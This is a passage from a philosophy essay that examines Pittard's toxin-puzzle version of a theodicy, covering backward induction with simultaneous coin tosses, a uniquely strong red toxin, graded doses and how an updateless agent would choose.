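Pittard also suggests that the era of human responsibility could end with 20 simultaneous choices instead of a single last one. If some people chose badly, God would have a reason not to intervene, namely to give responsibility to those who chose well.

In the toxin version, the billionaire would end the series by tossing 20 coins at once. He would give the agent a vial for each coin that landed heads, and for each that landed tails he would pay her $1,000,000 if she would have drunk a vial had that coin landed heads. Suppose first that she has to decide about each vial without seeing the other coins. An evidential agent would drink, because her choice is evidence about what she would do for the other 19 coins, which are together worth $9,405,000 to someone who would drink.

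But if she can see all the coins, a problem arises that Pittard does not discuss. If all 20 land heads, she cannot be paid, so she refuses every vial. Now suppose that 19 land heads and one lands tails. She is paid for the tails coin only if she would have drunk its vial had it landed heads. But then all 20 would have landed heads, and she would have refused. She therefore gets no payment and has no reason to drink the other 19 vials. If 18 land heads, she is paid for each tails coin only if she would have drunk with 19 heads, which she would not. The same reasoning applies to every smaller number of heads, down to one, so she never drinks.

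This is backward induction again, with the number of tails replacing the number of rounds left, and a little doubt about herself would weaken it in the same way. But it is awkward for the theodicy, because God would presumably see how all 20 people had chosen. A tie for last place would be no better than a single last choice unless God settled each case without considering the others.

### The red toxin

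A series with no known end can still contain a vial that the agent will not drink. In Pittard's variation, the usual toxin is green, but on exactly one toss the billionaire will offer a red toxin that makes the agent ill for twice as long. Before toss 23, he announces that the red toxin will be offered on that toss. Let the red toxin cost her $20,000 and the green $10,000.

If toss 23 lands heads, a policy of drinking every toxin will earn her the same from then on as a policy of drinking only the green ones, because the red toxin will never appear again. Drinking only the green ones spares her the red toxin, so she refuses to drink it. Because she would refuse, toss 23 pays her nothing on tails either. Before the toss, being willing to drink would have been worth $490,000.

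Pittard considers the objection that the same reasoning would let her skip any vial. Suppose toss 14 lands heads and the toxin is green. A policy of drinking every toxin except number 14 will earn her as much from then on as drinking them all, and it spares her an illness. If this is a good reason to skip vial 14, she has an equally good reason to skip every other vial, and she will never win anything.

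He replies that when a rational agent acts in a certain way, she adopts a policy for every situation she regards as relevantly similar. At toss 7, she would not have adopted the policy of skipping only vial 14, because it would have cost her the chance to win on toss 14. At toss 14, she would really be adopting a more general policy: whenever toss *n* lands heads, plan to drink every toxin except number *n*. Someone who follows that policy never drinks, so it would be irrational to adopt it. But skipping the red toxin does not commit her to skipping anything else, because no other toxin is the worst in the series.

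### What makes two rounds alike?

The reply depends on treating vial 14 as relevantly similar to the other green vials and the red vial as different from them. Pittard counts situations as relevantly similar if they share the features that gave the agent sufficient reason for her plan. Her reason for drinking a green toxin is that the future winnings far outweigh the illness. If she can expect nine more rounds, the winnings are $4,455,000 and the illness costs $10,000. For the red toxin, she compares the same winnings with $20,000. By Pittard's definition, the red toxin therefore seems similar enough for her plan to drink to cover it.

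He avoids this result by considering her reason for *refusing*, but his argument would work equally well for an unusually mild toxin. Suppose on one toss the billionaire offers a pale toxin that costs her only $5,000. Drinking everything except the pale toxin will earn her as much in future as drinking everything, and it spares her a slight illness. By the same reasoning, she should refuse the pale toxin, even though she drinks green ones that are twice as bad. She seems to be excused from drinking the red toxin because it is the only one of its kind, not because it is the worst.

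A list of toxins of different strengths makes the reply harder to defend. A short list on its own would have a known last round, so suppose the billionaire adds ten special doses to an open-ended series of green ones. He announces at the start that each special dose will come up once, and that they will cost her $11,000, $12,000 and so on up to $20,000. Pittard does not discuss such a list, but his argument appears to have consequences for it.

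If she is excused from drinking any dose that is the only one of its kind, she refuses all ten. If she is excused only from the worst dose, she starts by refusing the $20,000 one. The $19,000 dose is then the worst that she might still drink. Refusing it would commit her at most to refusing anything stronger, and she already refuses the only stronger dose. So she loses nothing by refusing the $19,000 dose, and the same reasoning applies to the $18,000 dose and the rest of the ten. The reasoning stops at the green toxin, because green vials may always come up again and refusing one means refusing them all.

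Suppose the ten doses arrive in order of strength, with the strongest first. After the $20,000 dose has gone, she faces a series in which one dose is worse than all the rest, as in Pittard's own example. Pittard could insist that being the worst of the whole series is special, while being the second worst is an arbitrary label, like being number 14. He would then have to explain why a past dose should make her drink the next one.

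The green vials are safe only because they are exactly alike. If no two doses in the series were equally strong, she might try to drink everything up to a certain strength. But she could refuse a dose at exactly that strength without giving up any future payment. She would then have to lower her limit, and the same would be true of any limit she chose. The harms people do to one another are seldom exactly alike, and a God who took every difference into account might find no two of them relevantly similar.

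Pittard could avoid this by grouping together all doses that are small compared with the winnings. The agent would then drink all ten special doses, but she would also have to drink the red toxin, which would belong to the same group. This might improve the theodicy, because Pittard admits that his treatment of the red toxin makes it hard to explain why God would permit an evil known to be much worse than any other.

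Human extinction is a harder case because it would be both the worst evil and the last. If someone does something that will destroy humanity, letting it happen cannot secure responsibility for later people in comparable situations, since there will be none. Pittard therefore doubts that his solution can explain why people have the power to destroy their species. He calls such limits uncomfortable but bearable.

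### The updateless agent at the last toss

None of this affects an updateless agent. She chooses her policy by its value before the first toss, and the payment on each toss depends only on what she would do with that toss's vial. Refusing vial 100 therefore gives her no reason to refuse vial 99, and she has no reason to refuse vial 100 in the first place. For a series of N rounds, a policy of drinking every time is worth

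N × (M − c)/2,

which is $49,500,000 for 100 rounds. If she left out the last vial, she would lose $495,000 of this.

She does not need to decide which rounds are relevantly similar either. If drinking a dose is as bad for her as losing x dollars, being willing to drink it is worth (M − x)/2, so she drinks whenever x is less than $1,000,000. She drinks the red toxin and all ten special doses. At the start, the ten special doses are together worth $4,922,500 to her, and Pittard's agent would give up all of it if the reasoning about graded doses is right.

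The drawback is that she also drinks when she is certain that it will bring her nothing. At toss 100, the earlier payments are in her account and no further toss will follow. She is in the same position as after heads in a single toss, so all the objections to drinking there apply here. The loss can also be large. Even if she would pay $990,000 to avoid the illness from the last dose, being willing to drink it would be worth $5,000 before the toss. If the coin then landed heads, she would go through that illness after the billionaire had made his last payment.
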